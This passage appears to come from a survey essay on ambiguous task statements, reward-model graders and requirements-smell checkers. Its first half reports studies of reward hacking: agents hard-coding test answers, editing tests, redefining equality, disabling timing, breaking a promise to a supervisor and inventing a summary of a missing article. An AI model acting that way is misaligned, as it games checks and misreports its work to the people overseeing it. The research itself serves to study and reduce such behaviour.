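A policy that reads cooperatively therefore has some protection against a grader that enforces the wrong reading, because it seldom produces the attempts that would earn a reward. The protection weakens as the group of attempts grows. If the policy takes the wrong reading 1% of the time, a group of 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of including it, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. In GRPO, a single pass among 64 attempts has an advantage of √63, or about +7.9. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage to about +0.98. Both versions make the policy more likely to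 take the wrong reading on similar tasks.

### When the grader is narrower than the text

A grader that accepts only one of the two lists is stricter than the text, because it rejects a result that a reasonable reader could produce. The Terminal-Bench tests that checked for a script at an unstated path had this fault.

The policy cannot tell from the text which reading is right, so it can at most learn which reading is usually rewarded in similar tasks. Suppose one company writes thousands of data-cleaning tasks, and its tests always require the policy to remove every copy of a repeated value. The policy may learn this convention and then delete both copies of a record when an ordinary user, who has never heard of the convention, asks it to remove duplicates.

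### When the grader is wider than the text

A grader is wider than the text if it accepts results that no reasonable reading allows. Suppose the test for the duplicates task checks only that no value appears twice. Both lists pass, but so does an empty list.

An empty list can earn more reward on average than honest work because it never fails this test. In a harder version of the task, with a large, messy file, nine of ten attempts might try to clean the file. Six of them succeed, and three leave a duplicate behind. The tenth attempt deletes everything and also passes. With seven passes in ten, each pass has an advantage of +0.65 and each fail −1.53. The nine honest attempts average about −0.07 and the empty file gets +0.65, so the update favors deleting everything, even though most of the honest attempts passed.

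Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured what happens when coding agents work toward tests that cover only part of a specification. They gave the agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent had a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, which the specification said they must. The measure was the gap between the two pass rates,

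Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size predicted the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21.

In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing one and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. No model's weights changed in this experiment, but selecting programs by score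 had the same kind of effect that training has on behavior.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination. In one database program, the visible tests separately checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and the agent wrote separate code for each. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though they say it was not deliberate. In much of it, the agent may simply have failed to write a difficult program, since stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap rose by 25 points.

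Human supervisors can leave similar gaps in their tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a separate suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from faulty programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The suite used during development contained only valid programs, so nothing in it rewarded rejecting faulty ones.

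### Tests that contradict the text

A grader can be too narrow and too wide at once, rejecting every solution the text asks for and accepting one it rules out. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately created this situation by having a language model change the tests in existing coding tasks so that no correct solution could pass. In the "one-off" version, one test required a wrong answer, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests required different answers for the same input. Each version had 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects.

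The main instructions told the model to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass meant the model had followed the tests instead of the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

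On the short problems, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt was itself badly written, because it told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests had therefore obeyed half of the instruction. But the second prompt did not ask the model to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still passed them more than 85% of the time. On the repair tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

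Giving the models a way to object worked better on those tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the attempt by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Most training tasks offer no such option, and stopping earns no reward.

ImpossibleBench measures finished models, so it does not show how they came to behave this way. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the effect of training directly by training gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks whose graders it could exploit. Its rate of exploiting the tests on new short problems from ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to exploit the tests.

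In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The models trained on the written rules had learned not to help anyone cause "serious harm". After the new training, they reasoned before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The figure for gpt-oss-20b without the rules was 34% after the same training. "Serious" is vague, and the models had learned to interpret it in a way that permitted whatever they were rewarded for. A clearer rule might have left less room for such arguments, but Khursheed and colleagues did not test that.

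### When the grader matches the intent

Suppose the author rewrites the task as "Remove duplicates, keeping one copy of each value", and the grader accepts exactly the results she would accept. A policy that tries to do what she wants and one that tries to satisfy the grader now give the same answer and earn the same reward, so neither the answers nor the scores can show which kind of policy training has produced.

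Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model followed its grader's preferences or another party's by changing what it believed about them. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership or the users, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its own documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The documents described each party's preferences but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

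Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learned more from the documents. Among the four main evaluations, the trend was clear on two and mixed on the others.

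Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed it to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

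According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite in each case. The late checkpoint could still understand what people wanted. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership prohibited breaking commitments, reasoned about how a grader would score the result, and broke the promise anyway.

Training on exploitable tasks had a similar effect. In a test of coding style, switching the grader's preference shifted the behavior of gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, while the shift was 86 points for a version trained to exploit its graders. In the same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift increased much less, from 2 points to 15.

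These results suggest that a trained policy might instead read a task statement as evidence about the grader. Given "remove duplicates", such a policy would choose the list that would probably pass the tests. This is usually the list the author wants, since most people who write tests intend the ordinary meaning of the instruction. The two lists can differ when the policy has evidence that the tests are careless or incomplete. Højmark and colleagues did not study ambiguous instructions, so this is an extrapolation from their experiments.

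### Misreading and reward hacking

A policy can earn a reward for the wrong behavior because it misread the task, or because it understood the task and did something else. Clearer writing should help in the first case but may do little in the second.

In the oldest examples of reward hacking, the agent has no instructions to misread. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that might hide objects in the wrong cabinets because its reward depends on how little clutter is visible. Language models do have instructions, and they often understand them well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this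 plan fit the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

METR also tried clearer instructions on another task. It told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, but o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most of its attempts. The problem persists in newer models. Højmark and colleagues report that in 2026 METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

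Some cases are less clear. METR found that on some tasks o3 consistently thought its exploits were what the user wanted. METR left one task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models had broken a rule to gain points or had forgotten it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace an outdated setting in a program, but the altered test required the program to prefer the old one. The model kept the old setting and said this was for "backward compatibility", meaning older programs would still work. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

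Researchers can investigate such cases by rewriting the ambiguous sentence without changing the grader. If the behavior disappears, misreading is a likely cause, although stricter wording may also make the model expect stricter grading. They can also ask the model what it thought the user wanted, but training affects that answer too. Højmark and colleagues' method gives stronger evidence because it changes only the model's belief about the grader. A model that had merely misread the task would have no reason to behave differently when that belief changed.

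Missing information is a good test of cooperative reading, because a cooperative reader knows when to stop guessing. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models small tasks stored in files, one of which was empty. They told the models that the grader would only check loosely that every task had an answer in the right format. A helpful assistant would report the empty file. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

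Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used this and seven other settings to compare four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in the coding settings than in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

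### The case for expecting cooperation

The contrast between the two readers is easy to overstate. Few current models would return [1, 3, 5] for "remove duplicates" unless the context suggested it. When most graders match what their authors want, cooperative reading is also a good way to earn reward, so training can strengthen it. Models trained on reasoning tasks also end up behaving differently from one another. In the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the Claude models exploited the settings least and xAI's Grok 4 most. A few bad task statements in a large, careful collection may do little harm, but none of these studies measured how many it takes to cause a problem.

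Human readers are not always cooperative. Grice notes that two people mending a car may have conflicting ultimate aims, because each may want to drive off and leave the other stranded. A contractor working for a fixed price wants to finish the customer's system, but also has a reason to choose the cheapest reading of every requirement. The ISO standard's warning about loopholes such as "as far as possible" implies that some suppliers will do less than the customer hoped. Courts that interpret a contract against its drafter also deal with parties who argue over wording.

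Still, people seem to exploit a scoring system less readily than some models do. METR paid human testers according to their scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. It adds that the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

People who exploit the wording of a requirement also face consequences that the requirement doesn't state. A contractor who answered "remove duplicates" by deleting the whole customer list would have met the requirement literally, but the customer would refuse to pay and probably hire someone else next time. If a policy did the same and the test checked only for repeated values, it would get the full reward, and the training update would make it more likely to delete the next list too.

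## Requirements smells and the tools that find them

A badly worded task statement is easiest to fix before anyone trains a model on it. Requirements engineers have long done a similar job with programs that search a specification for suspicious wording and mark it, much as a spelling checker marks misspelled words.

Such wording is called a requirements smell. In *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells*, Femmer and colleagues borrow the term from programming, where a "code smell" such as duplicated code is a sign that a program may be hard to maintain. They define a requirements smell as a sign of a possible quality problem, with a specific location in the text and a specific way to detect it. The phrase "as far as possible" qualifies because a program can find and underline it, but incompleteness in general has no particular location and so does not qualify. A smell may be harmless,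 so a person has to judge each one in context.

### How a checker works

A typical checker splits a document into separate requirements and runs a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word with its grammatical role and dictionary form. It then compares the result with lists and patterns and displays the matches as warnings. In an example from *Ambiguity Detection*, by Gleich, Creighton and Kof, the tagger labels "puts" as a verb with the dictionary form "put". Using dictionary forms, one entry in a word list can cover several forms of a word. The checker also has to match only whole words, or it would find "or" inside "more".

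Suppose that a small checker has two rules. Gleich and colleagues supply this pattern:

`up to (?!including|excluding)`

One rule matches "up to" unless the next word is "including" or "excluding". The other, from Femmer and colleagues, matches any comparative adjective or adverb, such as "faster".

The earlier aircraft requirement begins "For up to 12 aircraft". The checker finds "up to" followed by "12" and warns that the limit is unclear. This is a true alarm, because readers may disagree about whether the limit includes the twelfth aircraft. In "The login page shall reject passwords of fewer than 12 characters", the tagger labels "fewer" as a comparative, and the checker warns that the basis of comparison may be unclear. This is a false alarm, because the sentence compares the password's length with a fixed number.

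The obvious repair to the aircraft requirement, "For up to and including 12 aircraft", still matches the pattern because the word after "up to" is now "and". An author who kept rewriting until the warning disappeared would be trying to fix a sentence that was already clear.

The full tool by Gleich and colleagues has 38 patterns, taken from the handbook by Berry and colleagues and from writing rules at the engineering company Siemens. Most of the patterns match single words. The tool also marks every adjective and adverb, because people found many more of them ambiguous than the handbook lists.

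### ARM, QuARS and SREE

NASA developed ARM (Automated Requirements Measurement) in the 1990s. It counts commands such as "shall", options such as "may", and weak phrases such as "as appropriate". The counts cover a whole document, so a writer can't tell from them which sentence to fix.

QuARS (Quality Analyzer for Requirement Specifications) marks individual sentences and has separate dictionaries for different problems, which users can edit. In *Language and communication problems in formalization*, Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini ran QuARS on a 39-sentence description of a steam boiler's control program and themselves judged the warnings.

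| Dictionary | Example | Warnings | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "as soon as" | 10 | 9 |
| Vagueness | "satisfactory" | 4 | 3 |
| Weakness | "can" | 8 | 2 |
| Quantifiers | "each" | 7 | 1 |
| Disjunction | "or" | 9 | 1 |

Of these 38 warnings, 16 were true. "As soon as" is ambiguous here because it could require the program to act at its next step or just at some later time. Nearly every "or" was harmless. QuARS also looks for unclear references and unspecific nouns, but all of its warnings about them were false. It does not check for attachment or coordination ambiguity.

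SREE uses a simpler method, searching for words from large lists without analyzing the grammar. This avoids relying on taggers and parsers, which work out a sentence's grammatical structure and which Tjong and Berry (2013), in *The Design of SREE*, describe as inherently imperfect. The tagger that Gleich and colleagues used labels about 96% of words correctly. If its errors were independent, a 32-word requirement would have a 27% chance (0.96³²) of being labeled entirely correctly. Tjong (2008), in *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications*, treats any specification that contains "all", "and", "or", "if", "only", "it" or a plural noun as potentially ambiguous, which would include nearly all specifications.

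### Why Berry puts recall first

Berry argues that a checker's recall, the share of real problems it finds, should be close to 100%, even if false alarms lower its precision. If a checker finds only some of the misplaced uses of "only", for example, an analyst still has to search the whole document for the rest, and will miss them if they trust the checker. The only harm from a false alarm is the time spent dismissing it. *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement in Natural Language Requirements*, by Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues including Berry, leaves the final decision about every warning to a person.

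Femmer and colleagues reply that people use spelling checkers every day even though these miss errors. Many false alarms may also annoy people into ignoring the tool. Their checker, Smella, applies eight rules based on the ISO standard's list of wordings to avoid. They ran it on German texts from the carmaker Daimler, the chemical company Wacker and the web developer TechDivision, and on 51 specifications written by students. Smella produced over 11,000 warnings in more than 250,000 words, or about 44 per 1,000.

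In a sample of 616 warnings, the eight rules had an average precision of 59%, ranging from 96% for subjective language to 26% for vague pronouns. The pronoun rule produced more than half of all warnings, 25 of the 44 per 1,000 words. Many of its warnings were false because German grammar often leaves only one noun that a pronoun can refer to. English grammar gives fewer such clues, so the rule's precision could be different in English.

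Smella's average recall was 82% in four documents with about 16,000 words. But Femmer and colleagues did not count a problem as missed if Smella's dictionaries lacked the word, because someone could add it later. The 82% therefore overstates the share of vague wording that Smella found.

They counted a warning as correct if it fitted the definition of the smell, whether or not it mattered. When they showed 20 correct warnings to two practitioners at TechDivision, the practitioners considered 13 relevant and would have acted on 10. Combined with the 59% precision, this suggests that about three in ten warnings would lead to a change. For example, the practitioners would have changed a request to display checkboxes "more clearly", which no developer could implement as written. They kept another story, which asked for as little effort as possible, because the customer did not want to pay much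 for it.

A tool's measured accuracy also depends on who decides what is ambiguous. Gleich and colleagues asked 11 people to mark problems in about 100 German and English sentences. Their tool had a precision of 47% and a recall of 55% on the English sentences when measured against those marks. The researchers then added problems that the guidelines mention but the people had missed, and removed marks that contradicted the guidelines, which raised precision to 95% and recall to 86%. The tool's rules came from the same guidelines, so the higher figures mostly show that it applies them consistently.

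### Four tools on one train

*Using NLP tools to detect ambiguities in system requirements* (Bajceta, Leon and colleagues, 2022) compared four tools, ARM, QuARS, RETA and RCM, on 180 requirements for a train's propulsion system from the manufacturer Alstom. RETA checks requirements against sentence templates and looks for risky constructions, including plurals and the passive voice. RCM, Alstom's own tool, looks for options, subjective language, and vague and weak phrases. An experienced Alstom engineer had marked 74 of the requirements as ambiguous. The "by chance" column below gives the average number of ambiguous requirements in a random selection of as many requirements as the tool flagged.

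| Tool | Requirements flagged | Ambiguous | By chance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | 14 | 6 | 5.8 | 43% | 8% |
| QuARS | 148 | 63 | 60.8 | 43% | 85% |
| RETA | 176 | 73 | 72.4 | 41% | 98% |
| RCM | 41 | 28 | 16.9 | 68% | 38% |

RETA had a recall of 98% because it flagged nearly every requirement. ARM, QuARS and RETA were hardly better than chance at choosing which requirements to flag. Only RCM was clearly better, perhaps because Alstom's engineers had built it to catch problems in their own writing. These results depend on the judgment of one person, who may also have missed ambiguities.

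The same figures can test Berry's argument. If a tool flags F requirements and misses M ambiguous ones, its total cost is

cF + LM,

where c is the cost of examining a flagged requirement and L is the average cost of a miss. Suppose that examining a requirement takes one minute and always reveals the ambiguity. RETA then costs less than RCM if an average miss costs more than three minutes, because it flags 135 more requirements and misses 45 fewer. This supports Berry's preference for recall. But once a miss costs more than four minutes, examining all 180 requirements is cheaper than relying on any of the four tools. High recall saves work only if the tool also leaves a substantial part of the document unflagged.

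A warning can still help by directing attention to a specific word. In the experiment by Gleich and colleagues, the average person marked only 19% of the problems that the whole group had found. Bajceta and colleagues did not measure this benefit, because they counted a flagged requirement as a success if the engineer had also marked it, even if the tool and the engineer objected to different words.

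### Whether smells predict harm

Many checkers look for wording whose effects nobody has measured. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, cite their earlier review, in which only 18% of the publications had tested the effect of a quality defect. They therefore ran an experiment comparing two common smells: passive voice, which can hide who or what performs an action, and ambiguous pronouns.

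The 25 participants came from companies and universities. Each received four one-sentence requirements: one clean, one with a passive verb, one with an ambiguous pronoun and one with both. In the sentence with both, a research object is "stored in a document database if it contains a CC license", and "it" could grammatically refer to the object, its format or the database. The participants drew a domain model for each sentence, a diagram of the things the sentence mentions and the connections between them.

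Frattini and colleagues then estimated how often each flaw would lead to more or fewer errors than a clean sentence, accounting for people's experience and other differences. In the remaining cases, the number of errors would be the same.

| Error in the diagram | Passive voice: fewer / more | Ambiguous pronoun: fewer / more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connection | 10.5% / 11.5% | 5.2% / 44.6% |
| Missing connection | 25.0% / 45.0% | 20.2% / 51.2% |
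| Missing item | 29.6% / 32.5% | 24.7% / 40.1% |

The passive voice made people more likely to leave out connections but otherwise had little effect. Pronouns also led people to draw wrong connections, which are probably harder to notice because the diagram looks complete.

The experiment used only four sentences, so some of the difference may come from their subject matter. The raw averages also show less contrast, with 0.62 wrong connections per diagram for the passive sentence, 0.54 for the pronoun sentence and 0.08 for the clean one. The median for the passive sentence was zero, so a few diagrams with many errors may have raised its average. An earlier experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, which Frattini and colleagues cite, also suggests that pronouns cause errors. Students who translated requirements into more formal notation misinterpreted between 20% and 37% of the ambiguous pronouns.

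If these results hold more widely, some checkers prioritize the wrong smell. RETA issued 159 warnings about the passive voice on the 180 train requirements. Smella does check for pronouns, but about three-quarters of its pronoun warnings were false.

The effect of a smell can also depend on when someone reads the requirement. Gentili and Falessi (2025), in *Practitioners’ perceptions on requirements smells*, explain that a developer who works from an underspecified requirement early in a project may make choices that later details overturn. Late in the project, when no more details will come, the same gap gives the developer useful freedom. Staff at the defense company MBDA rated ambiguity and unverifiability as the most severe smells, but these ratings were opinions, not measurements of damage.

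### Smells in prompts

Two research groups have tested whether smells also affect language models that work from requirements. In *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 the code of five small games and 94 requirements. The task was to determine whether the code implemented each requirement and, if so, in which lines. With clean requirements, the models' yes-or-no answers were right about 95% of the time. This accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share of requirements with smells. Smells had no statistically significant effect on how well the models found the right lines.

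GPT-4o was right about 98% of the requirements with grammatical smells, such as vague pronouns, but only 83% of those with semantic smells. Of the 28 requirements with semantic smells, 13 contradicted another requirement. A word list cannot detect a contradiction, so a simple checker would largely miss the kind of smell on which GPT-4o did worst. Llama 3.1 did worst on lexical smells, such as subjective words.

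*On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, September 2026) tested code writing on four of the same games. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 filled in a Java program from 74 requirements, and tests checked each requirement separately. Each game had five versions of its requirements, ranging from clean to containing 9 to 17 smells. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

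| Game | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | Between 74.4% and 80.0%, no clear trend | Fell from 88.0% to 77.6% |
| Arkanoid | Above 88% throughout | Above 90% throughout |
| Snake | Fell from 71.4% to 67.1% | Fell from 64.3% to 52.9% |
| Scopa | Fell from 72.5% to 57.5%, unevenly | Between 81.3% and 90.0%, no clear trend |

More smells went with lower pass rates in several settings, but no correlation was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That correction required a p-value below 0.0033. With only five versions per game, even a pass rate that fell at every step would have a p-value of

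2/5! = 2/120 ≈ 0.0167.

DeepSeek-V3's results for Dice and Snake fell at every step and reached exactly this value. No correlation could have passed the corrected threshold, however harmful the smells were. Villamizar and colleagues warn that the lack of statistical significance is not evidence that smells have no effect.

Some of the smells also removed information. One clean requirement says the player with the most points wins, while its flawed version says only that "one player shall be the winner". The tests did not change, so a model had to guess the missing rule. Lower pass rates may therefore partly reflect missing information, not only ambiguous wording.

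All three models date from 2024, and nobody has repeated these experiments with current models, which are far more capable. Current models would probably pass more of the tests and use their knowledge of games to fill in more of the missing rules, but they cannot reliably guess an arbitrary number that the author left out.

### What a checker can do for a task statement

The archive task from earlier shows how much a checker might catch: "Write a script that exports old orders and invoices from the archive. All customers get a file. If an invoice is unpaid, mark it. Delete them after 30 days. Keep the export simple."

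The patterns published by Gleich and colleagues flag "old", "and", "All … a", "unpaid", "it", "after" and "simple". These warnings relate to about half of the ten problems found earlier, including whether customers share a file and when the 30 days begin. Some match a problem only by chance, such as the warning about "unpaid", which is flagged because it is an adjective and not because an invoice can be partly paid. The warning about "it" is false, since the word clearly refers to the invoice.

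The list contains "they" but not "them", so the tool misses the word that could make the script delete the shop's records. Adding "them" would be easy, but no new entry would reveal that the file format is missing or that "from the archive" might apply only to the invoices.

Even so, the check is quick. At the rate Femmer and colleagues found, a 300-word task statement would produce about 13 warnings. An author who spent ten seconds on each could review them all in just over two minutes, which adds little to the cost of a task worth hundreds of dollars.

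A checker cannot compare the statement with the grader, because it analyzes only the statement's text. It gives the same warning about "up to 12 aircraft" whatever the tests require, and it may give no warning about an unfair task, such as the Terminal-Bench one with the unstated file path.

An author can partly make up for this by using the warnings as a list of places to check in the grader. For "after 30 days", the author could look for a test with a 40-day-old invoice that the script exported yesterday. The exported file should still exist if the 30 days count from the export, but should be gone if they count from the date on the invoice.

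## Language models as readers and detectors of ambiguous requirements

A language model can sometimes detect ambiguities that a word list misses, because it can describe what a sentence might mean. A word list can flag "up to", for example, but it cannot show that "duplicate" has two meanings in a shop's customer list. Models also write code from requirements, so researchers have studied how much ambiguity harms that code and how well models detect it before writing the code.

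### Four ambiguous versions of each task

To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues built Orchid from 1,304 small Python tasks in two existing benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. They gave each task four ambiguous versions (lexical, syntactic, semantic and vague) and kept the original tests. They count a requirement R as ambiguous only if two plausible readings lead to programs with different outputs:

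∃ i, j ∈ I(R), ∃x: Fᵢ(x) ≠ Fⱼ(x).

Here I(R) is the set of plausible readings, and Fᵢ(x) is the output that reading i requires for input x. One lexically ambiguous version requires the strings that "contain given pattern". If the pattern is "a*", a program that searches for a literal asterisk finds no match in "aaa", but a program that treats the pattern as a regular expression, where the asterisk means repetition, does. The earlier pronoun that could mean either a file or its data would probably not count as ambiguous under this definition.

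Three instances of the model DeepSeek-V3 did most of the rewriting. The first inserted an ambiguity of a given type. The second checked that the type was right, that the readings led to different programs and that the sentence sounded natural. It could send the text back up to five times. The third described the readings. People then checked and corrected the 1,312 versions of 328 tasks, which took more than 246 hours, or about 11 minutes per version. Nobody checked the other 3,904 versions individually.

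Six models each wrote five programs for every version. The average share of programs that passed all the tests (Pass@1) was 7.22 percentage points lower for the ambiguous versions. Pairs of programs also conflicted more often, meaning that they got different results on at least one test. On the HumanEval tasks, the share of conflicting pairs rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. Programs from different models conflicted 51% of the time even on clear BigCodeBench tasks and 57% on ambiguous ones, so a conflict between two models is weak evidence that the text is ambiguous.

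### What the seven-point loss measures

One model accounts for much of the average. The table shows Pass@1 on the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks and the change in percentage points for each type of ambiguity.

| Model | Clear text | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | −29.1 | −28.7 | −30.1 | −29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.1% | −8.8 | −0.4 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
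| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 42.8% | −3.2 | +1.7 | −7.6 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.2% | −6.7 | +0.2 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.9% | −4.3 | 0.0 | −10.1 | −2.3 |
| CodeLlama | 6.2% | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

Yang and colleagues take GPT-4's losses as a sign that strong models can be unstable when the text is ambiguous, but its losses on BigCodeBench seem more likely to come from a fault in the experiment, such as a problem with extracting the code from its answers. They barely depend on the type of ambiguity. They also stayed near 30 points when one success in five tries was enough, although a model that switched between two readings should sometimes hit the right one. GPT-4 lost only 4 to 13 points on the HumanEval tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4 on the clear text and lost far less. Without GPT-4's eight BigCodeBench results, the average loss across the other 64 is about 4.4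 points.

The tests also enforce the original meaning even when the new text makes it unlikely, so a model can fail because it reads the text as most people would. One HumanEval task asks for the product of a number's odd digits, and its vague version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the tests require 15, but almost anyone would answer 180. The earlier "remove duplicates" example also comes from Orchid, and its tests require [1, 3, 5], which follows from the less common reading.

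The newest of the six models dates from January 2025, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much current models would lose. A better model would make fewer programming errors, but it still could not know that the author meant only odd digits.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest detector is a prompt that asks whether a requirement is ambiguous and, if so, why. Yang and colleagues gave their models this prompt with both the clear and the ambiguous versions. GPT-4 graded each answer by whether it missed the ambiguity, noticed it, identified the ambiguous phrase, or also gave plausible readings. GPT-4 was one of the models under test, which is a weakness, but it did not see which model wrote each answer, and its grades matched people's on 96% of a sample of 50.

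Precision stayed close to 50%. Each comparison had as many clear requirements as ambiguous ones, so flagging everything would score the same. With equal numbers, the share of clear requirements that a detector flags is

f = R(1 − P)/P,

where R is its recall and P its precision. On the semantic ambiguities in the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 3.5 had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50.3%, so it also flagged 99% of the clear requirements. The highest precision, 58.5%, came from DeepSeek-V3 on vague HumanEval tasks, and there it still flagged about 63% of the clear ones. Some of these alarms may have been right. Yang and colleagues removed example inputs and outputs from the originals before rewriting them, and a task without its examples can have more than one reading.

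Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the syntactic ambiguities in the same BigCodeBench tasks but found the right phrase in only 25% of them, which makes its warnings less useful.

The same thing happened with requests from real users. *Demystifying Feature Requests* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) draws on 476 requests for new features in the Mastodon and Signal apps. Two people examined a sample of 100 and marked 57 as incomplete. GPT-4o had a recall of 100% and a precision of 57.1%, about what it would get by calling every request incomplete. Adding six worked examples to the prompt raised the precision only to 58.8%. The two people agreed only moderately about which passages were ambiguous, with scores of 0.55 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so even a good detector could not have matched both of them.

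Models make the opposite mistake, asking too few questions, when they can choose between asking and writing code. Fang and colleagues gave six models the 419 incomplete tasks in ClarifyCodeBench. At each turn, a model had to ask one question or submit its program. The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. When Claude reasoned at length before responding, it asked only 0.24. GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the tasks in this setup, compared with 52.5% when it had the complete text.

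Some of the lost points came from ordinary mistakes. In one task, a program had to simulate a stack of 100 cards through at most 100 operations, and the benchmark's annotators had deleted a sentence saying that the stack would never be empty. The model wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed, although the remaining text mentioned the 100 cards.

These results suggest that how often a model reports ambiguity depends largely on the prompt. A model asked directly whether a requirement is ambiguous tends to look for a second reading, which nearly every sentence has, while a model asked to write code tends to pick one reading and continue. Neither response shows whether readers would disagree about what the requirement means.

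A model's explanation of why a requirement is ambiguous may be more useful than a yes or no. In an industrial study, *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs* (Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025), eight experts gave models' explanations an average of 3.84 out of 5 for qualities such as usefulness and relevance. This supports using a model to explain a suspected problem, but the ratings do not measure how many problems it misses.

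### Retrieving what different readers know

"Real-time" may mean within milliseconds to a software engineer and every hour to a manager. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, try to find such differences by imitating readers with more or less knowledge of the field. Their method has four steps:

1. A model lists the terms that readers might take differently and writes a question about each, such as how often a "regular" report should appear. If it lists none, the requirement passes.
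2. The system searches the rest of the specification. If the model judges that the text answers every question, the requirement passes.
3. Otherwise, the system looks for answers in three collections of Wikipedia pages and takes the three closest passages from each. For one specification, the "novice" collection had 99 pages, the "intermediate" one 5,385 and the "expert" one 31,774.
4. The system combines one passage from each collection in all 27 possible ways and calculates how similar their meanings are. If no combination contains three passages that are all similar enough, it flags the requirement.

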